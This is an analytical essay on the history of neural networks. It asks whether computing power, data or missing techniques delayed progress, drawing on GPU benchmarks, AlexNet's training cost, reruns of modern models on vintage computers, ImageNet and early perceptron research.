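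The GPU's 73-fold advantage is partly due to the CPU running more slowly on large networks. Training this design takes roughly 10 FLOP per weight per example, so the reported times imply that the CPU ran at 12 to 14 billion FLOP/s on the two smaller networks but only about 4 billion on the two larger ones. The GPU ran at 150 to 270 billion on all four. Its advantage fell to about 10-fold on a network that connected each neuron to just a small patch of the image, which requires many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones.

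Others reported even larger speedups for convolutional networks. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, claimed a speedup of about a hundredfold on NVIDIA GPUs, and wrote that training on large sets of high-resolution images was too much for ordinary CPUs. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, found that the main calculations ran 125 to 150 times faster on a GPU than on a 2.4 GHz Core 2 Duo.

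Alex Krizhevsky, then a student in Toronto and later the first author of the AlexNet paper, gave sizes and times that imply his CPU program ran at only about 2 billion FLOP/s. If it had been as efficient as the best CPU results from Raina and colleagues, allowing for the slower clock, the GPU would have been around 25 times faster, which is still a large gain but much closer to the lower factors that other researchers found. Krizhevsky also wrote that he had found no other GPU program for this calculation, although Chellapilla and colleagues had published one three years earlier. Some of the delay in using GPUs therefore came from researchers not hearing about one another's work.

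His first results also show why speed mattered even when it didn't immediately produce a better system. His network, which had a single convolutional layer, learned to sort small colour pictures into ten classes. It got about 58% right, while the best other method he had tried got about 65%. Training took 20 minutes. It would have taken nearly two days on his CPU, by his own ratios, leaving him far fewer chances to learn what to change. At the end, he wrote that the next step was to add more convolutional layers.

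Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, soon used the speed of GPUs to win competitions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led the group, gives its history in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (Schmidhuber, 2021). In 2010 the group broke records on handwritten digits with ordinary deep networks trained by plain backpropagation, without the layer-by-layer preparation that many researchers thought necessary. The next year Cireşan's GPU program trained deep convolutional networks about 60 times faster. It produced DanNet, which won four image contests in a row in 2011 and 2012. In the traffic sign contest, DanNet misclassified 0.56% of the images, while people misclassified 1.16% on average.

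Schmidhuber has a stake in this history because he thinks AlexNet gets credit that his group deserves. But the contest results are still strong evidence, because they came before AlexNet. In his view, AlexNet's newer training techniques helped but weren't really needed to win contests, and the only important task at the time was to speed up known methods with GPUs.

### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

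In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) described a network that learned to recognise faces and cats from unlabelled pictures. They trained it at Google for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. They suspected that earlier attempts had found only simple features, such as edges, partly because researchers had shrunk their networks and datasets to finish training in a reasonable time.

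Hooker contrasts this with a paper from a year later that, she writes, did the same task with "only two CPU cores and four GPUs". That paper, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), describes three machines, each with two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker's figure seems to describe one of the three machines and to count its two processors as two cores.

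In the corrected comparison, the team could train a network of a billion weights in a couple of days with 12 GPUs, so each GPU replaced over 1,300 cores. Raina and colleagues had found that one GPU was at most about 130 times as fast as one core, and the GTX 680 was perhaps three times as fast as their GPU on similar work. Together, these figures would make a GTX 680 up to about 400 times as fast as a core, which suggests that the remaining factor of three or more came from using the hardware better.

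Coates and his coauthors had GPUs that could calculate how to adjust 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending the results to another machine over an ordinary network would have taken at least 8 seconds. They therefore bought much faster network equipment and made each GPU responsible for one part of the picture, so that less data had to travel.

They also changed the network to suit the chip. In the original design, each neuron took input from its own patch of the image, which made the matrix of weights mostly zeros, and their first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs capable of over a trillion. They then grouped the neurons into blocks that took input from the same patch, so that each block became an ordinary dense multiplication, and the main calculations ran at 700 to 885 billion FLOP/s. This is a small example of the selection claim, because the team preferred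 one version of a network to a similar one that ran two or three times slower on a GPU.

The comparison also weakens one of Hooker's stronger statements, that on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible to train deep neural networks with multiple layers". Google trained its nine-layer network entirely on CPUs, although this was so expensive that hardly anyone outside Google could have paid for it.

Coates and colleagues also found a case where extra computing power didn't help. They used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many as in their replication of Google's network. Its best face-detecting neuron was 86.5% accurate, compared with 88.2% for the smaller network, and its accuracy on cats was also lower, at 69.4% compared with 73.0%. Guessing would have scored 64.7%. Computing power was no longer what limited this method in 2013, and the team suggested that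 networks of this size might need new algorithms.

### Training AlexNet on older machines

AlexNet used much less hardware than Google's network and had much more influence. Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on two NVIDIA GTX 580s, which were ordinary gaming cards, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the right label was among its five best guesses for 85% of images, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Its design differed little from LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in his 1998 network.

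AlexNet's design suggests that training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Running one image through the network takes about 1.4 billion FLOP, because each filter's weights are reused at many positions, and training takes about three times as much once the backward pass is included. The team used about 1.2 million training images roughly 90 times each. They reported that training took five to six days, which implies that the two cards together averaged about a trillion FLOP/s. That is around half the top speed Coates and colleagues measured for one overclocked card of the same type, so the estimate is reasonable.

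The next table shows how long the same number of operations would take on other machines. The fastest computer of 1997 was ASCI Red, which the US government built to simulate nuclear weapons. It ran at just over a trillion FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. For an ordinary processor of 2005, the table uses the speeds implied by Raina's tests, which is generous because Raina tested a processor a few years newer.

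| Machine | Speed assumed | Time for AlexNet's training |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s | 32 million years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1 trillion FLOP/s | 6 days |
| Dual-core desktop CPU, mid-2000s | 4–14 billion FLOP/s | 1–4 years |
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | 1 trillion FLOP/s | 5–6 days |
| Titan, 2012 | 6.75 quadrillion FLOP/s | 74 seconds |

The benchmark overstates how fast ASCI Red would have trained a neural network, because its thousands of processors would have spent much more time waiting for data. At a quarter of the benchmark speed, the run would have taken a little over three weeks. So the hardware to train AlexNet existed fifteen years before anyone trained it, though nobody had a suitable collection of labelled images at the time.

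A researcher with one desktop computer in 2005 could not practically have trained AlexNet, because a single attempt would have taken years. A department with fifty such desktops could have split the work and done the arithmetic in a week to a month. The machines would also have had to copy the weights between them after each of about 840,000 adjustments. By Coates's estimate of network speeds, each copy would have taken about 2 seconds, adding nearly three weeks in total. A determined group might therefore have finished a run in one to two months.

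### Possible and affordable

Researchers could therefore have been short of computing power in two ways. Either no machine on Earth could have run the experiment, or one could have, but nobody who believed in the idea could get enough time on it. MIT FutureTech's calculation shows the first kind of shortage for large language models until at least the 2010s. For AlexNet, the shortage was of the second kind from about 1997 onward.

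The second kind depends on opinion as well as price. At MIT FutureTech's prices, a run like AlexNet's would have cost about $60 on Titan in 2012 and over $40 trillion on ENIAC. At some point between those two machines, the price must have been high for a professor but trivial for a government. Whether anyone would pay depended on how promising neural networks looked, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to other methods. Understanding AI quotes Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, as saying that most people in her field saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy NVIDIA's cards, then asked the company for a free one, which it refused to give him.

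A sceptical field is also unlikely to pay for enough attempts. The six days in the table cover one run with settings that already worked. Finding such settings takes many runs, and fifty runs would have occupied ASCI Red for most of a year. Nobody was likely to lend the world's fastest computer for that long to test an unfashionable idea. With two gaming cards, a student could make fifty attempts without persuading anyone that the idea was good.

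This supports a moderate version of the claim that computing power set the pace of AI ideas. Cheap GPUs mattered more because they let a few believers in neural networks run the experiment without the field's approval than because they made it possible. On that view, researchers were waiting partly for the hardware and partly for it to become cheap enough that they didn't need skeptics' support, and the field could have shortened the wait by some years if it had believed in neural networks.

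The last years of the wait are harder to attribute to hardware. In 2009, a single GTX 280 running at the speed Raina and colleagues reached could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about three weeks, although the network would have needed some rearranging to fit in the card's 1 GB of memory. Li's team published ImageNet the same year. Even so, support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, and a deep neural network did not win until 2012.

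## What do modern methods rerun on old machines show?

The estimate for AlexNet on ASCI Red assumes that somebody already knew which network to train and how. Several programmers have since tried something similar, running modern networks on old computers or retraining an old network with modern methods. Their results show that old hardware could do a surprising amount, but they don't establish one programmer's claim that hardware had little to do with AI's slow progress.

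### Training a transformer on a PDP-11

In *ATTN/11* (2026), the programmer dbrll reports training a small transformer on his own PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer with 32 kilobytes of memory. The network has 1,216 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) and learns to reverse a list of eight digits. An ordinary program can do this in a line or two, but the transformer has to learn from examples that each output digit depends only on a position in the input. Attention does this sort of routing well.

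The network reached 100% accuracy after 350 training steps, which took 5.5 minutes, and then reversed all ten lists in a final test. Each step used one list, so the network had seen at most 350 of the 100 million possible lists and could not have memorised the answers. Training took about 20 million arithmetic operations, and training AlexNet took 25 billion times as many.

His first version, written in Fortran, was much slower. He estimated that it would need 1,500 training steps and about 6.5 hours on the real machine. He then gave different parts of the network different learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), which cut the estimate to 600 steps and 2.5 hours. Finally, he rewrote the program in assembly language, using whole-number arithmetic because the machine had no floating-point circuits. He stored values as multiples of 1/256, used finer multiples of 1/32,768 for the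 backward pass, and looked up the softmax's exponentials in a table. Training became about 70 times faster on the same hardware, because each step took about a sixteenth of the time and the network needed about a quarter as many steps.

He also avoided Adam, a popular modern training method that sets a separate step size for each weight, because it would have tripled the memory needed for the parameters. He used a simpler method instead and tuned three learning rates by hand.

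LeCun's threshold for training networks with real multiplication was about a million multiply-and-add steps per second. The experiment also suggests that this was too high for very small networks, since the PDP-11 trained one at around 30,000 steps per second.

Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* mistakenly reports that dbrll trained the transformer on a 1960s IBM computer as well. His earlier program, Xortran, ran on an IBM 1130 from 1965, but it trained a simpler network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. He only guessed that his slow first version of the transformer might take a week on the IBM.

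### Models that old machines only ran

The other demonstrations on old hardware ran models already trained on a modern computer. Running a model takes far less computation than training it, because training adds the backward pass and must process a very large number of tokens before the model is useful.

AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes a transformer with about 25,000 parameters that runs on a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with a 1 MHz processor. The model has two layers and produces about one token a minute. The training program uses Python and PyTorch, today's usual tools, and the finished model goes onto a floppy disk.

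At first the attention didn't work. To fit the attention scores into whole numbers, the program shrank them so much that the softmax gave every position nearly the same weight. Keeping three more bits of each score fixed the problem. A programmer in the 1980s who ran into the same fault, without knowing that attention worked elsewhere, might well have given up on attention.

Even the working model produces mostly nonsense. On the discussion site Hacker News, one user typed that they were on fire and got back "IGLAY!" Others preferred ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Another suggested that a Markov chain, which picks each word based on statistics about the previous one or two, would run faster, but its text would also be strange. None of them measured the difference, but it isn't clear that a transformer this small is better than the methods people already had, so it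 might not have impressed anyone if it had been invented in 1982.

Ordinary PCs from the 1990s do better. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a short program for running small language models, along with several models he had trained to write simple stories. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes running two of these models on a Pentium II, which Tom's Hardware identifies as a 350 MHz machine, then 26 years old. Yeo (2025) ran the same models under DOS on even older PCs.

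The table gives their measured speeds and an estimate of how long training would have taken on each machine. The estimate assumes 20 tokens of training text per parameter and three times as much computation per token as running the model. It ignores memory limits.

| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second when running | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.08 | 87 days |
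| Pentium, 200 MHz (1996) | 260,000 | 15.32 | 12 days |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (about 1998) | 260,000 | 39.31 | 5 days |
| Pentium, 200 MHz (1996) | 15 million | 0.43 | 66 years |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz (about 1998) | 15 million | 1.03 | 28 years |

So somebody with a good home computer in 1998 could probably have trained the smallest of these models in a week, if they had had the design and the training text. The larger one could run on the same computer at about a token a second, but training it would have taken decades. EXO Labs also estimates that a model with a billion parameters would produce about one token every two minutes, but it extrapolated that figure from a part of the model small enough to fit in memory.

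### Retraining a digit reader from 1989

Karpathy's own experiment ran an old network on a new machine, which makes it better evidence about what researchers didn't yet know. In 2022 he reprogrammed the network that LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training the network, which has 9,760 parameters, took the original team three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation and took Karpathy's laptop 90 seconds. An A100 GPU was slower than the laptop, probably because the network is tiny and learns from one image at a time.

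The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST, a larger and later collection, to the same 16 × 16 pixels. LeCun's team had reported 102 errors on 2,007 test images, and Karpathy's copy of their network made 82. The copy is therefore not an exact reproduction, but he could still use it to compare methods.

He then added modern methods without making the network bigger. He replaced the measure of error with cross-entropy, now standard for classification, and switched to AdamW, a version of Adam. Next he shifted the training images by up to a pixel in each direction, so that the network saw more variety. Finally he replaced the curved function in each neuron with ReLU, a simpler one that sets negative values to zero, and at the same time added dropout, which randomly switches off some of a layer's values during training so that the network can't depend too much on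 any of them. In a separate experiment, he increased the number of training images about sevenfold.

The last column of the table scales up the original three days by the number of images processed.

| Version | Training images | Passes through them | Test errors | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| With cross-entropy | 7,291 | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
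| And AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
| And shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| And dropout with ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 10 days |
| 1989 methods, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 89 days |
| All modern methods, more data | 50,000 | – | 24 | – |

Modern techniques cut errors by about 60%, more data cut them by about a third, and the two together cut them by about 70%. Differences of ten errors or so could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show whether cross-entropy or AdamW helped. The later improvements are too large to be due to chance. Karpathy judged each change on the same test images, which probably makes the final figures look slightly better than they should.

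Karpathy concludes that collecting more data would have been an effective way to improve the system in 1989, without slowing the network in use. But training would have taken about 30 times as long, or three months on the original workstation. Better techniques would have improved the results more, with about ten days of training. For this network, a lack of ideas limited accuracy more than a lack of data did, and those ideas could have been tested without a faster computer.

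The same experiment also shows the limits of what new ideas can do on small machines. Karpathy built a small vision transformer (a transformer for images) with roughly as many parameters and operations as LeCun's convolutional network, and it did worse. He notes that several other important inventions, such as residual connections (which let a layer's input skip past it), become relevant only in much larger networks. A researcher in 1989 could have thought of any of these ideas, tried it and sensibly dropped it. Karpathy thinks he too would eventually have needed a bigger computer to make further progress.

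LeCun's team wrote the 1989 network in Lisp, using a simulator that Bottou and LeCun had built the year before. As far as Karpathy can tell, the simulator let people describe a network much as they do in PyTorch today. This counts against Hooker's account of programming languages. Lisp may have suited symbolic AI better, but a small group could still make good neural network tools with it.

### Was hardware never the bottleneck?

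The PDP-11 programmer drew a much broader conclusion from his experiment, writing on Hacker News that "the hardware was never the bottleneck, the ideas were". For toy problems he is probably right. Even his slow Fortran version would have finished overnight, so nobody needed a faster computer to learn that attention can reverse a list. But his project notes also say that 6.5 hours was unacceptable even by 1970s standards, because many people shared these machines and computing time was valuable. If a run of a few hours was too long, hardware was a constraint of some kind.

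He supports his claim with two larger examples. By his account, a Cray X-MP, a supercomputer from 1984, could sustain 0.8 to 1 billion FLOP/s with four processors, enough to train a language model with 7 to 10 million parameters in about six months. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so for 10 million parameters and 200 million tokens the total is

6 × 10,000,000 × 200,000,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

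At 0.8 billion FLOP/s, the run would take 174 days, which agrees with his estimate. But the speed is his own figure, and at half that speed the run would take nearly a year.

As with AlexNet, one successful run is only a small part of the computing time needed, and a hundred runs would take the Cray nearly 48 years. But researchers don't test every idea at full size. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs a hundredth of the computation, so a hundred small trials would take only 174 days, and adding one full run would bring the project to about a year. This shortcut works only if the best design at small scale is also the best at large scale, and Karpathy's miniature transformer shows that it may not be.

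His other example is a Cray T3E from the mid-1990s, which he says "could have handled" the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. He doesn't say how much text the model would be trained on. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 2.5 billion tokens and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The T3E must have been slower than ASCI Red, the fastest computer of 1997, so training would have taken at least about three weeks. At a quarter of ASCI Red's speed, it would have taken twelve weeks, or almost a year with four times as much text.

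| | Cray X-MP, 10 million parameters | Cray T3E, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text assumed | 200 million tokens | 2.5 billion tokens |
| Speed assumed | 0.8 billion FLOP/s | 1 trillion FLOP/s (upper limit) |
| One run | 174 days | 3 weeks |
| A hundred full-size runs | nearly 48 years | about 6 years |

Both single runs therefore look possible on paper, if somebody had the training text and exclusive use of the machine. That is enough to refute the claim that no computer before the 2010s could have trained a useful transformer of any size. But researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas are good, so it doesn't show that ideas were the only bottleneck.

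### What hindsight leaves out

People who rerun a modern method already know that it works. When the PDP-11 programmer's first version learned too slowly, he had good reason to adjust the learning rates rather than abandon attention. He also took his task, reversing a list, from the tests in Tensor2Tensor, the software library Google used for the original transformer in 2017.

dbrll also had modern help. He first checked the arithmetic in Sheaf, his own machine learning framework, which can trace every intermediate result and flag numbers that go out of range. He used AI tools for assistance and did most of the tuning on an emulator because the real PDP-11 kept needing repairs. Karpathy likewise tested his changes on a laptop that ran the network about 3,000 times faster than LeCun's workstation.

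The advantage of knowing the answer grows quickly with the number of choices. A design with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 possible combinations. Trying them all at full size would take the X-MP nearly 490 years, while someone who already knows the right one needs a single run. If each decision helps or hurts regardless of the others, researchers can instead start from one design and change one decision at a time, which takes 11 runs, or a little over five years.

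Karpathy's results suggest that the decisions affect one another. Switching to ReLU by itself gave no substantial gain. Training for more passes didn't help much until he had started shifting the images. Cross-entropy eliminated the training errors but slightly increased the test errors, so a researcher who kept only changes that immediately reduced test errors would have rejected it.

Even counting the failed experiments, though, the computing time wasn't always prohibitive. If Karpathy's improvements had taken a hundred trials of a week each, a laboratory with ten of the 1989 workstations could have run them all in ten weeks. For small networks like LeCun's, the machines were fast enough to search for better training methods, and researchers could have found them years earlier if they had thought to try them.

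## Were data and technique missing as well as hardware?

Better training methods would have helped LeCun's small digit reader of 1989 more than extra data, but larger systems may have lacked other things. The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in a 2016 Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that the usual shortage was of data. The essay compares the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for six of the most publicised AI advances of the previous thirty years.

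| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 years | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under 1 year |
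| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

The algorithms were about 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that good algorithms often sit in the literature until somebody has a large, high-quality dataset to try them on. If so, building datasets could speed up AI much more than inventing algorithms.

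But the ages depend heavily on what Wissner-Gross chose to date. Different choices would make several of the algorithms look recent and some of the data look old. In five of the six cases the system used a variant of an older algorithm, and he counts from the original. GoogLeNet's own design, for example, was new in 2014. He dates some of the datasets, however, by a recent update or release. Watson's documents came partly from Wikipedia, which began in 2001, but he counts them as one year old because they were last updated in 2010. The Arcade Learning Environment was new software for running games that were mostly about thirty years old.

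He also left out hardware. IBM had rebuilt Deep Blue with new chess chips for the 1997 match, so by his reasoning the chips delayed computer chess more than the six-year-old collection of games did. Any input that people renew every year or two will look like the constraint in a comparison like this. Because he picked only successes, the table can't show how many large datasets led to no breakthrough.

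Wissner-Gross also predicted that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long creative pieces or pass standardised exams within a few years. Language models were doing both by 2023, but they used the transformer, which appeared a year after his essay, and far more computing power than anyone used in 2016.

Face detection is better evidence for his view. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros thinks data solved this problem around 2001, as Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* reports. Three different algorithms worked about equally well and none needed much processing power, so it is hard to attribute the success to a clever algorithm or a fast chip. He credits the realisation that the programs also had to train on pictures without faces. But anyone could have collected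 such pictures years earlier, so researchers had lacked the idea of using them rather than the pictures themselves.

### What ImageNet supplied

The data for ImageNet took years of work and a lot of money. Fei-Fei Li's previous dataset, Caltech 101, had 9,000 images. AlexNet had 60 million weights, or about 6,700 for every image in Caltech 101, so it could have memorised the whole set without learning anything general. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million images from the ImageNet contest, which brought the ratio down to 50 weights per image.

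The full ImageNet had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. A mentor had told Li in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." According to Understanding AI, Li's team took the categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, by keeping only countable things. The team found candidate pictures through web searches, but people had to check them. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each picture.

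For two years the mentor seemed to be right. Eleven teams entered the first contest in 2010. The winner used support vector machines, which look for the best boundary between classes and usually worked from hand-designed image features. By Li's account, the winning entry was only slightly better than existing work. The 2011 winner used the same kind of method and barely improved on the 2010 result. So the new data did little to improve results from the methods most researchers were using.

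Deep networks didn't need ImageNet to do well on narrower tasks. DanNet beat people at recognising traffic signs in 2011 after training on fewer than 40,000 images. ImageNet added a test so broad that researchers couldn't easily dismiss the winning network as good only at a narrow task.

A rich and determined sponsor might have built the contest dataset by the late 1990s, but Li recalls that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data". If three people each looked at every one of its 1.4 million images for five seconds, the checking would take about 5,800 hours, or three years of one person's work. If nine in ten candidate images were wrong, it would take thirty years of work, which a government could still afford. The training images would fit on about 360 CDs at AlexNet's resolution, even uncompressed. Finding a million varied digital photographs would have been much harder before the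 web filled up with them.

### What the training techniques fixed

Even with enough data and a fast computer, a deep network may fail to learn because signals grow or shrink as they pass through its layers. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random starting weight with variance v (the average square of the weights). If the inputs have an average square of 1, the sum has an average square of nv, and each further layer multiplies that by nv. With 1,000 inputs and typical weights of 0.01, nv is 0.1, so after eight layers a typical signal is 10,000 times smaller than at the start. The corrections in the backward pass shrink similarly, so the early layers hardly change.

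Weight initialisation can keep signals the same size from layer to layer by giving the starting weights a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit. LeCun and colleagues recommended this rule in a 1998 guide to backpropagation, and in 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio adjusted it to account for the backward pass as well. Researchers could have derived either version with pencil and paper, and neither needs extra computing power, since the rule affects only the starting weights.

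**Rectified linear units**, or ReLU, fix a similar problem inside each neuron. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by the slope of the neuron's function at every layer. The slope of the logistic function, a common S-shaped function, is never more than 0.25, so over eight layers it makes the correction at least 65,000 times smaller unless large weights compensate. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so its slope for them is 1, and it needs less computation than an S-shaped function. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in 1969, but it became popular only after several groups tested it between 2009 and 2011. Krizhevsky and his coauthors reported in 2012 that a small network reached a given training error six times as fast with ReLU as with an S-shaped function.

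ReLU also changes the best starting weights. It sets about half the signals to zero, so the weights should start with a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, as Kaiming He and colleagues pointed out in 2015. With a variance of 1/n, a signal would shrink about 33,000-fold over thirty layers.

**Dropout**, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, reduces memorisation. AlexNet's 50 weights per training image still left it plenty of room to memorise, and its developers found that it overfitted badly without dropout. Dropout takes one line of code, but it roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed. Of the techniques here, it depended most on hardware, because it helps most when a network is large for its data, and few people had the computing power to train such networks earlier.

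Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced **batch normalisation** in 2015. For each neuron, the computer finds the mean m and standard deviation s of its values over a batch of examples, replaces each value x with (x − m)/s, and then applies a scale and shift that the network learns. This keeps the signals at a steady size throughout training, while initialisation controls them only at the start. Ioffe and Szegedy matched the accuracy of an existing image network in a fourteenth of the training steps. But AlexNet had succeeded without the method three years earlier, so its absence can't explain why deep networks took until 2012 to win.

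That leaves initialisation and ReLU as the most plausible missing techniques before AlexNet, though neither was strictly necessary. Schmidhuber's group set its handwriting record in 2010 with plain backpropagation and a GPU, which suggests that a fast enough chip could partly make up for slower training methods.

### What the perceptron researchers lacked

In the 1960s, researchers lacked a way to train a network with more than one layer. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to classify patterns by adjusting a single layer of weights. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main groups had given up before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book proved that a single-layer machine couldn't do certain simple tasks, and it is popularly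 credited with ending this work.

The simplest such task is XOR. A single neuron gives 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. To get XOR right it needs

- t ≥ 0, so that it gives 0 when both inputs are 0
- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that it gives 1 when either input alone is 1
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it gives 0 when both inputs are 1

The second line implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the third line. One extra neuron solves the problem. If its output h is 1 only when both inputs are 1, then x₁ + x₂ − 2h is above 0.5 when exactly one input is 1, and not otherwise.

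Researchers already knew the limits of single-layer networks in 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain them in a review. They could design the extra neuron that XOR requires by hand, but they had no general rule for learning its weights. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could train a first layer if the second stayed fixed. Widrow said they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in the general case. By the mid-1960s his rule for training single neurons was working well in radio antennas, so he moved to that work. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, was running out of money and switched to a robot that used symbolic AI. Memories of such decisions may be unreliable after 25 years, but Nils Nilsson of that group wrote in 1965 that no efficient training procedure was known.

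Rosenblatt carried on with much less money than he wanted. His main funder, the US Office of Naval Research, typically gave $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Olazaran also writes that symbolic AI researchers at ARPA-funded centres "monopolised" access to computers. But Marshall Yovits, who had been responsible for Rosenblatt's naval funding, doubted that more money would have helped, because "the means of implementation were not there".

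Yovits was thinking partly of hardware, but the computers of the time were good enough for small tests, such as dbrll's XOR network on an IBM 1130 from 1965. The largest machines could also have trained useful networks. Training LeCun's digit reader took about 65 billion FLOP, and the CDC 6600, the fastest computer of 1964, could do roughly a million FLOP/s, so it would have needed about 18 hours. If the machine cost $7 million and ran constantly for five years, each hour cost about $160, and the run would have cost about $3,000. Buying the time commercially could easily have cost several times as much. A $50,000 grant would have covered a few attempts, though probably not the long search for a good design.

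The main obstacle for neural networks in 1965 was that nobody knew how to train one with several adjustable layers. Yovits was therefore probably right that a large perceptron would have been pointless.

Beliefs about neural networks mattered more after 1969. Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to single-layer networks, but many readers took them to apply to neural networks in general. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that the potential of networks with more layers was still mostly unexplored. Olazaran argues that the dispute ended because Minsky's side had more allies and resources, and that the evidence left room for a different conclusion. His interviews suggest that this explanation fits the 1970s better than the 1960s, when believers in neural networks gave up on a problem they couldn't solve.

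Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but it became popular among neural network researchers only in 1986, through a paper by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams. Faster machines can't easily explain why it caught on then, because by Moravec's account typical AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout those twelve years. Computers of that speed did get much cheaper, which let more people experiment. Still, fashion may well have delayed the field by most of a decade, since few people were looking for a way to train a kind of network that most of their colleagues had dismissed.

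### Do data and ideas follow computing power?

MIT FutureTech replies that data and algorithms are themselves largely products of computing power. Large collections of digital text exist because hundreds of millions of people had computers and an internet to write on. Scanning old books takes software that recognises printed letters, a form of AI that improves with more computing power. IBM's Candide translation project, started in 1988, relied on digitised records of the Canadian parliament, a collection only just large enough for simple word statistics. ImageNet likewise depended on web search and Mechanical Turk.

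This argument is mostly convincing for data. But the computing that produced the data was in homes and offices, so a supercomputer a thousand times faster in 1985 would not have filled the web with photographs. People also had to write the text and check the images, and MIT FutureTech accepts that this labour would have been very expensive.

The claim about ideas is that researchers with faster machines would have found the missing ones sooner, partly because algorithms that can use the extra power work better on such machines. One way to test this is to look for ideas that needed little computing power to try but still came late. Backpropagation is the best example, since a computer from 1965 could have used it to train a network on XOR. ReLU is another, since it came into wide use forty years after Fukushima used it in his networks.

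Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are harder to explain by a lack of hardware because they require just one addition per number. *Five Months in Munich* (akmaier, 2026), which discusses an essay by Schmidhuber on his own group's history, reports that Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter worked out in 1991 why training signals vanish and proposed connections with a weight of exactly 1 to preserve them. Researchers used this idea in the LSTM in 1997 but applied it to ordinary deep networks only in 2015, first in highway networks and then in ResNet.

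A defender of MIT FutureTech's view could say that a technique that takes little computing power to run may still take a lot to discover. If the signal halves at each layer, a network with three layers keeps an eighth of it, which is tolerable, but one with thirty keeps only about a billionth. Most researchers had only enough computing power for shallow networks, so they had little reason to look for a remedy. That probably explains much of the delay in ordinary networks. But a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so even a small one behaves like a very deep network. Hochreiter used recurrent networks to find both the problem and a remedy on the computers of 1991, and by 1993 Schmidhuber's group was solving problems that involved 1,200 steps.

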